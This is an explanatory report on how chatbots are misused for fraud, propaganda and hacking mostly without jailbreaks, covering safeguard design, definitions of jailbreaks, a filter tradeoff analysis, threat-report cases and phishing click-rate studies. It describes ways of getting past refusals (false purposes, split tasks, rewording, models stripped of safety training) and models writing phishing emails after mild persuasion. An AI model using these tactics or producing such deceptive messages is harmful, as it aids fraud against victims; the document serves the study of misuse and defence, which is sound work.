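# Malicious uses of chatbots that never required a jailbreak

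## What a jailbreak is, and what a chatbot does without one

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write text and computer code in response to requests in ordinary language. Some people use them for fraud, propaganda or hacking, so the companies train their models to refuse requests that look harmful or forbidden. Users who want an answer anyway have developed jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques designed to make a model do something it would otherwise refuse.

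Much harmful work doesn't require an answer that a chatbot is supposed to refuse. A fraudster may want a polite email, a propagandist may want a translation, and a hacker may want a short working script. Chatbots provide the same things to millions of people with ordinary reasons for asking. A permitted output is an answer that the model's safeguards allow, whatever the user later does with it. If most abuse relies on permitted outputs, counting jailbreaks misstates how much misuse there is and where it comes from.

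That claim can only concern documented abuse. Most of the documentation consists of threat reports, in which companies describe abusive accounts or operations they found and banned, and the companies choose what to publish. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations from scams to espionage, Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones.

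### The safeguards around a chatbot

A provider can act against misuse when it trains the model, while the model is answering, when it sets rules for customers, and when it decides whose accounts to close.

Chatbots refuse requests because they are trained to. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained its models to comply fully if a prompt looked safe and refuse outright if it looked harmful. The paper illustrates the weakness of this approach with two prompts that asked o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered in full when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the prompt stated the aim more bluntly.

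With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a training method that grades the answer more than the request. One automated grader scores each practice answer for safety and another scores it for helpfulness, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores. An answer that clearly breaks the content rules gets a reward of zero, however helpful it is. A general overview, or a refusal that points to a safe alternative, can still score well. For requests that touch on crime, the test became whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method made answers safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and kept safety about the same on openly malicious ones.

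The change kept an older rule that a chatbot should refuse a user who states a clear intent to do harm, even if the information itself would be allowed. This rule probably accounts for most refusals of fraud requests. A payment reminder contains no dangerous detail that a grader could mark down, so when a chatbot refuses to write one, it is usually because of something the fraudster chose to disclose.

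Classifiers are separate automated systems that label requests or answers as allowed or forbidden. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company runs several at once, each a version of Claude that checks for one kind of harm during the conversation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. Coverage is uneven. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* mentions real-time safeguards in "select domains", and the two programs it names for giving vetted users looser safeguards are for cybersecurity and the life sciences.

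A provider's usage policy sets out what its model may be used for. Anthropic's policy bans content for scams, extortion and phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up money or access). OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". Both companies also ban getting round their safeguards, as a separate offence. Anthropic lists jailbreaking under abuse of its platform, alongside stolen payment cards and evading a ban, and lists phishing under fraud. A fraudster can therefore commit either offence without the other.

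Anthropic applies penalties to the account. It may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 succeeded. The ban total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or connected from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so it is not a count of misuse, let alone of jailbreaks.

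### Breaking the policy without defeating a refusal

A chatbot refuses a request based on what the conversation contains, while a usage policy also covers what people do with the output afterwards. As a result, refusals often don't match policy violations. Anthropic tells its users that meeting a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", since a security instructor or crime novelist may ask an innocent question that looks suspicious. People can also violate the policy without being refused, for example by using the answers to ten ordinary requests to rob a company.

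OpenAI makes the same separation in its own documents. Its Model Spec is a public statement of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which has further layers of usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. One reason OpenAI gives for writing some rules in detail is that a model has only the current interaction to work from, and rarely has information about the user's intent or what will happen to the answer.

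The chatbot outputs of a serious operation can be dull, as a Russian case from October 2026 shows. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a news summary of OpenAI's own report, describes a covert influence operation, an organised attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. The group ran a sham think tank in Latin America, largely to damage Ukraine's reputation there. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. Yet the group mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it use the model to produce campaign material. The rating applies to the whole operation and does not measure how much ChatGPT contributed. Even so, using ChatGPT for any purpose was a breach, since OpenAI does not allow access from Russia and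 the operators had to disguise their location.

If the answers look ordinary, a provider has to detect the breach some other way. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a case study of accounts that used ChatGPT to support phishing and scripting, part of the evidence came from outside the chat. Someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the email address used to register one of the accounts. Anthropic also condenses many interactions into summaries to find behaviour that "might appear violative only in aggregate". This is account-level detection, which looks for abuse in the pattern of an account's activity rather than in a single request.

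### Five routes to the same email

Suppose someone wants an email that will persuade a company's accounts department to send money to the wrong bank account. They could get one in five ways.

1. A plain request with nothing false in it. The user asks for a short, courteous reminder that an invoice is due. Honest suppliers send such reminders every day, and the user says nothing about who is asking or why. The fraud enters later, when the user adds the bank details and picks the victim.

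2. A request with a false purpose, meaning an untrue account of who is asking or why, given so that the request looks legitimate. The user wants something more pointed, perhaps a message that imitates a known supplier and presses for quick payment, and claims to need it as a specimen for staff training. Real security trainers ask for the same thing.

3. A split task, or a refused request reworded until the model allows it. The user might ask for the layout of a business letter in one conversation, a translation in another and a firmer tone in a third, then put the pieces together. Or, after a refusal, the user leaves out whatever gave the purpose away and asks again for the rest.

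4. A jailbreak. The user asks openly for a fraudulent email, or knows that the model would refuse to write one, and applies a technique designed to overcome the refusal.

5. A product with no safeguard against that use. The user takes the openly fraudulent request to a model that nobody trained to refuse it, or to a copy from which someone has removed the safety training. There is no refusal to defeat. OpenAI points to one way in which such products can arise: training a new model on the outputs of an existing one can pass on its capabilities without its safeguards.

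The finished email might be identical in all five cases, but the remedies have little in common. Refusals that are harder to bypass would help against jailbreaks. They wouldn't stop a plain request unless the provider was willing to refuse honest suppliers too, and they wouldn't affect a product that another company or a hobbyist had released without protection. A more suspicious model would catch some false purposes and split tasks, but it would also turn away more trainers and translators.

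The claim about misuse is that most documented abuse took routes other than route 4. This is a claim about the number of cases, to be checked against incident records, and a small share of cases could still account for much of the harm. Anthropic uses the word "uplift" for how much more harm someone can do with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have used. In its reports it tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, none of which can be measured by counting the cases that took each route.

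Some operations use more than one route. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that abusers usually combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, and that they may use different AI models at different stages. A group could get its emails by simply asking one chatbot and its malware from a model without safeguards, and anyone counting cases would have to decide whether to count that as one or two.

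### Where a jailbreak begins

The bigger difficulty for any count is that researchers do not agree on how much the word "jailbreak" covers.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, gives a fairly strict definition. An attacker takes a harmful prompt, *P*, that a safety-trained model would normally refuse, applies a transformation, *T*, and sends the result, *T*(*P*), to the model. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer fulfils the malicious intent expressed in *P*. The answer is judged against the original prompt because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

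A fraudster's plain request for a payment reminder is not a jailbreak under the definition in *SoK*, which requires that the procedure aim to make the model violate its safety policies. A polite reminder about an invoice violates none. Without that requirement, the formula could cover almost anything, since a fraudster who thinks "help me rob this company" and types a request for a payment reminder has, in a sense, transformed a harmful prompt into a harmless one.

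When the user lies about their purpose, the same test gives no clear result. A model's rules may allow it to write a sample phishing email for a training course, but not the same email for a thief. If the thief claims to be preparing a course, whether the model has violated its policy depends on whether its answer is judged by the stated purpose or the real one. Several papers lean towards judging by the real one. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes existing attacks as a kind of disguise, in which the attacker hides the malicious intent of a harmful query in a new prompt, and a false purpose fits that description well. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, including persuasion and a family that combines impersonation with fictional scenarios. *JailBound* (2026) has a category for persuasion and deception, and another for attacks that combine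 several tactics so that "each piece looks harmless alone", which is close to a split task.

"Jailbreak" can reasonably cover both lying to a chatbot and attacking its refusal with a clever prompt, since both get the user something the model would have refused if asked honestly. But this broad usage groups together two failures with different causes. Developers can train a model to resist a technique that no honest user would have reason to use, but that resistance won't distinguish an honest instructor from a thief when both send the same words.

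Rewording is also awkward for the strict definition, which assumes there is a settled fact about what the model "would normally" refuse. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this. It used 115 sets of prompts, in areas that included fraud and deception, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task. It put the ambiguous version to 20 models in five wordings with the same meaning. On average, all five answers were safe in 53% of the sets, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the outcome changed with the wording in 25%.

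"Unsafe" in that experiment means that an automated grader found the answer harmful. Outright refusals to the ambiguous prompts were very rare, so the figures do not measure how often a second attempt gets past a refusal. The prompts were also synthetic, and the grader agreed less with human ratings on the ambiguous ones than on the rest. Even so, if phrasing alone can determine whether an answer is safe in a quarter of the sets, some users will get unsafe answers by accident. That does not seem to be a jailbreak, but rewording a request repeatedly until one version works does seem to be one.

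Defining a jailbreak narrowly, as a technique aimed at the refusal itself, separates failures that have different remedies, though some cases could still be classified either way. If every false purpose, split task and reworded request counted as a jailbreak, the claim that malicious uses didn't require one would have to rest on plain requests and unprotected products alone. The definition also affects how some of the gravest incidents are classified, including the espionage campaign described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002.

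## Why a single request rarely reveals its purpose

A supplier and a thief who ask a chatbot for the same payment reminder get the same email. Whether that email is fraudulent depends on who receives it, whether the invoice exists and what the sender adds afterwards, and the chatbot has none of these facts when it answers.

### What the text leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, turned this observation into a general argument about misuse. Their main example is a phishing email, which might tell an employee that a project deadline is close and that they need to open an attachment. Colleagues send each other emails like that all the time. The malicious part is the attachment, or the web page behind a link, and an attacker has no reason to show either to the model. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only way to make a model refuse to write phishing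 emails is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

The same reasoning applies to propaganda made from accurate statements. A model that refused every request for false information would still summarise a true news story, and a propagandist could then publish the summary in a misleading context. The essay cites research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did, so a rule against falsehood would not prevent most of that harm. Requests to translate a text, modify code or build a website are similar. OpenAI places them in a "gray zone" where only the context shows whether someone is abusing the model.

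Sometimes even the person making a request doesn't know its purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, which developed biological weapons and employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed they were doing basic or defensive research. If a chatbot had asked those researchers what their work was for, they would have answered honestly but incorrectly.

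Narayanan and Kapoor treat jailbreaks as a separate problem that may be fixable. Better training might one day make a model refuse everything its developer wants it to refuse, but a model asked to write an email would still have no access to the malicious attachment sent with it. They therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in the scanners that check incoming email.

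Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model can refuse to make them without knowing anything about the user. Their essay originally put intimate images made without the subject's consent in the same group, until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the subject has consented. They accepted the correction but still think developers can reasonably refuse all requests for nudity, whereas refusing all requests for emails would be hard to justify.

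It is easy to confuse the claim that a model can't tell good requests from bad ones with the claim that society would lose too much if the model refused them all. The model is equally unable to tell them apart for nude images and for emails, but society loses far less if nobody can get the images.

### Blocking misuse and blocking use

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, meaning that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI also hinders good ones. The paper proposes judging a measure by multiplying two ratios.

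Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a caught use)

If the product is above 1, the harm the measure prevents outweighs the value it destroys. The effect terms are there because catching a misuse may not prevent it. For example, a thief who can't get a chatbot to write an email may write it himself.

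Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests to draft an email, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. The provider installs a filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the legitimate ones. The filter stops 9,500 of the 10,000 malicious requests, but it also blocks 999,900 of the 99,990,000 legitimate ones. Although the filter sounds accurate, fewer than 1% of the requests it blocks are malicious.

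The result depends heavily on how common malicious requests are. In the table, only the malicious share changes, while the filter and the 100 million requests stay the same. The last column shows how much harm an average malicious request would have to do for the filter to prevent as much harm as it causes, as a multiple of the harm of blocking one legitimate request. This assumes that blocking a malicious request prevents all of its harm.

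| Malicious share | Malicious requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Blocks that are correct | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 95 | 999,999 | 0.01% | 10,526 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,500 | 999,900 | 0.9% | 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95,000 | 999,000 | 8.7% | 10.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 950,000 | 990,000 | 49% | 1.04 |
| 1 in 10 | 9,500,000 | 900,000 | 91% | 0.09 |

Real detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) covers detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to make a model follow an outsider's instructions. If one input in ten were an attack, 89% of one detector's alarms would be correct. At one in a hundred the figure would be 43%, and at one in a thousand, 7%. Results from test sets that are half harmful therefore reveal little about how many flags will be wrong where harm is rare, as *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter, points out.

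A filter can be worth having even if most of the requests it blocks are honest. Suppose each mistaken block wastes 50 cents' worth of an honest user's time, and the average malicious email would have cost somebody $500. In the 1-in-10,000 case, the filter prevents $4.75 million of harm and wastes about $500,000 of honest people's time. Judging a filter therefore requires an estimate of the cost of each kind of mistake, as well as the share of blocks that are correct.

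The case for blocking gets stronger as the potential harm gets worse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, recommends imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message and choosing the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Some tasks might be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could use them to hurt others. Nearly all the blocks at that proportion, shown in the first row of the table, are mistakes, but the risk of a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily justify them. Other tasks are fine, according to Anthropic, even if most of the people asking mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to the other users is large.

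However, the example overstates the filter's benefit because it assumes that blocking a request prevents the harm. The thief could still write the email by hand or ask another chatbot. If blocking requests prevented only 5% of the harm, the filter in the $500 example would prevent about $240,000 of harm and cost twice that amount.

It also assumes that malicious emails look different from honest ones. If the supplier and the thief send the same words, a filter that works only from those words must block both at the same rate. A filter that blocks 1% of honest requests would then stop 1% of the malicious ones, or 100 out of 10,000. If each wrongly blocked request costs 50 cents, the filter breaks even only if the average malicious email would have done about $5,000 of damage. Real fraud falls between these cases, since some thieves ask for things that few honest people want.

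Some production filters have error rates far below 1%. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI hardware that also surveys how companies screen their traffic, gives figures for the classifiers that Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. The first version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, and a later system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month. If the invented filter matched that 0.05% rate and still caught 95% of malicious requests, it would block about 50,000 legitimate emails, and 16% of its blocks would be correct. But Anthropic trained these classifiers from written rules about which content is allowed, so they detect something present in the text. Their low error rate is not evidence that a filter could do equally well on ordinary emails.

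Anderljung and Hazell think that restrictions on what a model can do are warranted when other measures don't suffice, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. They apply this test to spear phishing, in which an attacker tailors a message to one victim. They doubt a provider could tell such messages from marketing emails, and expect that stopping a model from writing them could noticeably interfere with legitimate work. They think better screening of incoming messages may be the most effective measure. They do favour restrictions on software that designs new toxins, because the harm could be severe and is hard to limit once someone has the weapon.

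### Harmless pieces of a harmful project

The payment reminder is a single document, and the request for it doesn't show how the thief will use it. When a request covers only one part of a larger project, much of the missing information is about the other parts.

In September 2026, Anthropic described a Russia-based user, labelled GTG-27006, who used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for the Russian government and defence industry. The user claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The work fell into five streams:

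- magnetometers (instruments that measure magnetic fields) made in Germany, bought through a distributor in China
- several thousand solar wafers of the grade used in space
- oxygen systems for an aircraft crew
- a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard
- computer and encryption systems from Russia's state platform for defence purchases

Claude found intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong, drafted requests for quotes in three languages and wrote formal tender specifications. The user combined Claude with software that controls a web browser to collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender and merge the spreadsheets. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because the quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seem "individually mundane".

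Asking a Chinese distributor for a quote is routine, and so is asking about import costs. Combined with a Russian delivery address and a customer in the defence industry, these requests amounted to a way around European trade controls. The emails to suppliers also hid the end user, describing the buyer as someone who worked in foreign outreach for an unnamed research organisation. A supplier who received one would have had almost as little evidence of its purpose as a model asked to translate it.

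Not all of the requests in this case were "individually mundane". From the same account, the user also had Claude help with briefings in Russian to a director, which described the purchases as a way to evade European controls. The briefings acknowledged that the controls blocked direct supply and explained how the goods would travel through a "sanctions-neutral jurisdiction". Anyone who read them would have known what the quote requests were for. Most of the requests left out the purpose because the user had no need to mention it when asking for a price. For some orders, Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer had any link to the Russian state, so the harm done by each purchase is uncertain.

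*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) confirmed through experiments that people can combine permitted outputs into something harmful.

A provider's task is easier when it can examine a whole account, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect investigations after the fact to work better than decisions about individual queries. But those investigations usually begin after the model has answered.

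### When the purpose shows

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* is more moderate than its title, and they had written that training models to refuse is not useless. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. They disagree mostly about how often a request contains enough information to act on.

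Some requests do reveal their purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to whittle a knife. Claude should explain, but not if the user says they want the knife to kill their sister. Claude may also stay wary for the rest of that conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking. Wording can also be evidence of purpose. Someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix is probably curious or careful, but a demand for detailed instructions for making a dangerous gas deserves more hesitation, even though the underlying chemistry is the same.

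Anthropic argues that, in biology, people who are open about their malicious intent are often unsophisticated, since more capable actors make their research look beneficial. Refusing people who announce their plans therefore does little against a well-organised group. It may still prevent a good deal of harm, because a beginner probably gains more from a chatbot's help than an expert does.

Earlier messages can also provide context that a single message lacks. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes safeguards for when one message seems harmless but a pattern within or across conversations is more worrying. Much of this work concerns violence and, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains, people in distress. Such users often return to the same subject, and their messages may become more alarming. A thief who needs only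 one polite email gives the model much less evidence of its purpose.

By September 2026, OpenAI was using context more widely. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra responded more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in severe cases where the danger comes from the wider context rather than an explicit request, and that it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk. The supplier and the thief can then get different answers to the same request, but only if OpenAI already has reason to suspect the thief.

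### Judging the answer instead of the user

OpenAI's newer training method, safe completions, grades the answer more than the request, so the model depends less on guessing what the user wants. When given the pyrotechnics question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the specifications, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers. An honest engineer could use that reply, though it would give a bomber little help.

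Yuan and colleagues measured the effect in two ways. They first compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two products also differ in many ways besides their safety training, so the gains can't all be attributed to it. Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment that compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. It confirmed the gain on dual-use prompts but found slightly worse results on malicious prompts about crime and other wrongdoing.

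Unsafe answers from the newer models tended to be less dangerous. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Most of these grades came from another AI model, so OpenAI also recruited people to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's content rules. In the controlled experiment, they rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse, a difference small enough that Yuan and colleagues call it a match. The gain in helpfulness was much larger. Reviewers found the new model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version's in 30%, with the rest tied.

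These results weaken the argument from missing context when the danger lies in technical detail. If a model can leave out the dangerous part and still help an honest user, its answer doesn't have to depend on who is asking. This approach works for a good deal of biology and some hacking, but it doesn't help much with a payment reminder, which has no dangerous part to leave out.

The experiment couldn't have detected that failure, because the graders judged each prompt's intent from the prompt alone. They would have labeled a thief's request for a courteous reminder benign and a well-written reminder a safe and helpful answer.

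## Phishing and other deceptive messages

Researchers can measure how well a deceptive email works by sending it to volunteers, or to staff during security training, and counting how many click the link. Several teams have done this with AI-written emails. OpenAI and Google have also described how real groups used chatbots to write such emails, though the companies often can't see what happened after the text left the chat.

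### From a target to a sent email

An attacker who wants to tailor a message first has to learn about the victim. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) automated this step by connecting OpenAI's GPT-4o to a search engine and a simple web browser. The tool usually read two to five sources about a person, then wrote a profile of their work, interests and colleagues. The profile was accurate and useful for 88% of the people in the study and described the wrong person for 4%. Doing the same research by hand took about 23 minutes per person. The models never refused to do this research. Heiding and colleagues think this is because safeguards work less well when a model is using tools, but a recruiter or journalist would also ask a model to look up someone's recent work.

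State-backed groups use chatbots for the same kind of research. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a group that used Google's Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials. Shortly afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to all of those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Few published cases connect a chatbot request to a real phishing campaign so directly. A North Korean group that poses as corporate recruiters used Gemini to look up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies. The May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* adds that attackers asked models to map the finance, security and human resources departments of large companies. It also reports that malicious users, like ordinary ones, most often use these models for research and troubleshooting.

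A chatbot alone can draft a phishing message, translate it and adjust its tone. In a case from October 2025 that OpenAI called "Phish and Scripts", Chinese-speaking users with apparent links to Chinese intelligence work produced phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. Their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American universities and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party. They typically asked for a short, formal and polite email from an invented academic, industry contact or conference organiser, then asked the chatbot to change the tone, use a particular region's terms or mention a particular institution. They still left in obvious mistakes, such as implausible contact details in the signature.

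The requests in a second case were even closer to ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation it calls "Silver Lining Playbook", in which users probably based in China used ChatGPT to draft emails to American state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. Writing as a supposed Hong Kong consultancy, they offered well-paid, confidential advisory work. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and asked ChatGPT to tailor the invitation to it. The users always tried to move the conversation to a video call, and one account also asked for help installing software that swaps faces in live video. OpenAI compares the emails to the way a foreign intelligence service approaches recruits, but concedes that some requests looked like plausible recruitment messages. It could not tell whether anyone sent the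 emails or replied to them.

To send the email, an attacker needs a mail server, a believable sender address, a web page behind the link, and a way to use whatever the victim gives away. A text-only chatbot doesn't have these, but it can help write the code for them. The users in "Phish and Scripts" asked for help with programs that would communicate with an infected computer over an encrypted connection, list what was running on it and carry out remote commands. They also wanted wrappers around existing scanning tools and small changes to make their code less conspicuous. Some of this work resembled malware that security companies had already linked to the same groups. OpenAI judged the users competent but unsophisticated, because they discussed the finer points of encryption but protected their traffic with a single unchanging key.

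OpenAI concluded that ChatGPT gave the users fewer language errors and quicker fixes, but no new offensive capability. In the hacking cases it published that month, its models refused openly malicious requests, and most of what the users obtained came from "otherwise innocuous requests". The users also looked into automating mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model, but OpenAI doesn't know whether they went ahead.

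### How an honest email and a phishing email can match

The text of a phishing email may reveal little about its purpose, as the emails in the 2024 study show. Human experts wrote one that invited students from all disciplines to apply for research assistant posts and gave a deadline. An example from the AI tool complimented a researcher on a recent paper, proposed a collaboration and linked to the project details. A real university lab could have sent either email. Heiding and colleagues conclude, much as Narayanan and Kapoor did, that a high-quality phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions.

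Another result from the same study seems to contradict this. When asked how suspicious a set of emails looked, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. But a detector that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none in a sample that small. The legitimate emails also came from the researchers' own inboxes, so they weren't matched to the fake invitations. And Claude could see the sender's address, which a chatbot usually can't see when someone asks it to draft a message.

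Some phishing emails do reveal their purpose. In Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, four chatbots wrote fake demands from the US tax authority that threatened legal action over an invented debt. OpenAI also banned Korean-speaking users whose draft emails imitated government bodies and financial companies. Few honest users need emails like these, so a model can reasonably be stricter about them than about conference invitations, but attackers can send the invitations instead.

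### Automated spear phishing in 2024

*Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with 112 participants, in which people were still better than AI at phishing. Between 30% and 44% of recipients clicked on emails from GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people designed using a set of persuasion rules.

A year later, Heiding and colleagues found no such gap. They recruited 101 people around universities, offered each a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They then assigned each person at random to one of four groups:

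- ordinary spam, lightly adapted, which 12% clicked
- an email by human experts, which 54% clicked
- emails researched and written entirely by AI, which 54% clicked
- AI emails that a person could correct before sending, which 56% clicked

The AI emails cost about four cents each, while researching and writing one by hand took about 34 minutes. The study has since appeared in a journal as *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), with the same click rates.

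With about 25 people in each group, one click moved the rate by four percentage points, so the AI and the experts tied only approximately. The comparison also favoured the AI, which tailored each email to its recipient, while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. This was a fair test of what each method can do with little effort, but it doesn't show that AI writes as persuasively as an expert who has the same information about the victim.

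When Heiding and colleagues openly asked for a phishing email, most models refused. The models complied once the researchers reworded the request so that it no longer revealed its purpose. The researchers call this circumventing the safeguards, but the models would not have refused an attacker who had never mentioned phishing. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), a 2024 study by Roy and colleagues found that GPT-4, Claude and other commercial models could convincingly imitate well-known brands in phishing material without a jailbreak.

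### Older volunteers in 2025

Reuters reporters generated several dozen emails with five chatbots and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work. Reuters and Heiding then tested these on 108 older people in California who had volunteered for a study about email. Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked a link.

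The experiment had no comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have written better or worse emails. Reuters mentions a benchmark from Proofpoint, a cybersecurity company, whose clients' employees fell for 5.8% of the test emails they received. The AI emails did slightly worse on that measure, with 12 clicks from 268 emails, or 4.5%. The 11% figure is higher because it is the share of volunteers who clicked, and each volunteer received up to three emails. The volunteers may have been unusually careful, because they knew they were in a study and the emails arrived within a few days of each other.

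Five of the six chatbots that Reuters tried mostly refused openly fraudulent requests, but complied after mild persuasion or when given a false purpose. The sixth, Grok, wrote a phishing email when openly asked for one, adding a warning not to use it. The answers also varied by chance, and Grok refused one blatant request but accepted it a few minutes later in a new conversation. Google retrained Gemini after hearing about the results, and newer models have since replaced the versions Reuters tested, so these failures may no longer occur.

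Heiding and Lermen also ran a more systematic test, with 40 prompts on each of six models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help, and each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more categories. Despite the word "jailbroken" in the paper's title, half of the prompts used no technique for getting past a refusal. Ten were openly malicious, and another ten asked for the message without mentioning a criminal purpose, for example an emotional appeal for money from one family member to another. An automated grader classed a model as "jailbroken" if it wrote the phishing message, even when the prompt used no such technique. An overall rate from such a test therefore combines attempts to get past safeguards with requests that could be legitimate.

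### A university's staff in 2026

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial to compare personalized and generic phishing emails written by people and by AI. The trial was part of a German university's compulsory security training and targeted 7,741 staff addresses. To personalize emails with AI, a program searched the web for the recipient's address, took the first five results, wrote a profile and composed an email from a suitable invented sender. A senior security researcher wrote 100 emails by hand from the same kind of information, with five minutes to research each one and two to write it. Everyone else received a generic email, written either by a person or by AI.

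| Type of email | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give the first rate as 10.0%, because they divide by the 3,310 emails they sent rather than the number delivered. They describe the result as almost three times the rate for generic phishing. Part of that difference comes from the recipients, because personalised emails could go only to people with information about them online, while most generic emails went to people with none. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who had information online, and they clicked more often, at rates between 3.3% and 7.6% depending on the subgroup and the email. Among similar people, personalising the email seems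 to have come closer to doubling the click rate than tripling it.

People were least likely to click on the AI emails written from the longest personal profiles, apparently because the models paraphrased a detailed profile into something vague but stuck to the facts when they had only a few.

The person's emails did more than twice as well as the AI's. Only 99 were delivered, so the true rate could plausibly be from 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above 10%. This is a better comparison than the one in 2024 because both sides tailored each email to its recipient. However, the AI side used fairly small open models running on the researchers' own computer. ChatGPT produced better profiles when the team briefly tried it with a few consenting people, and the models available at the end of 2026 are far stronger than any of these. By contrast, KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful,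 BYU research finds* reports that Brigham Young University researchers found people more likely to fall for AI-written scams than human-written ones.

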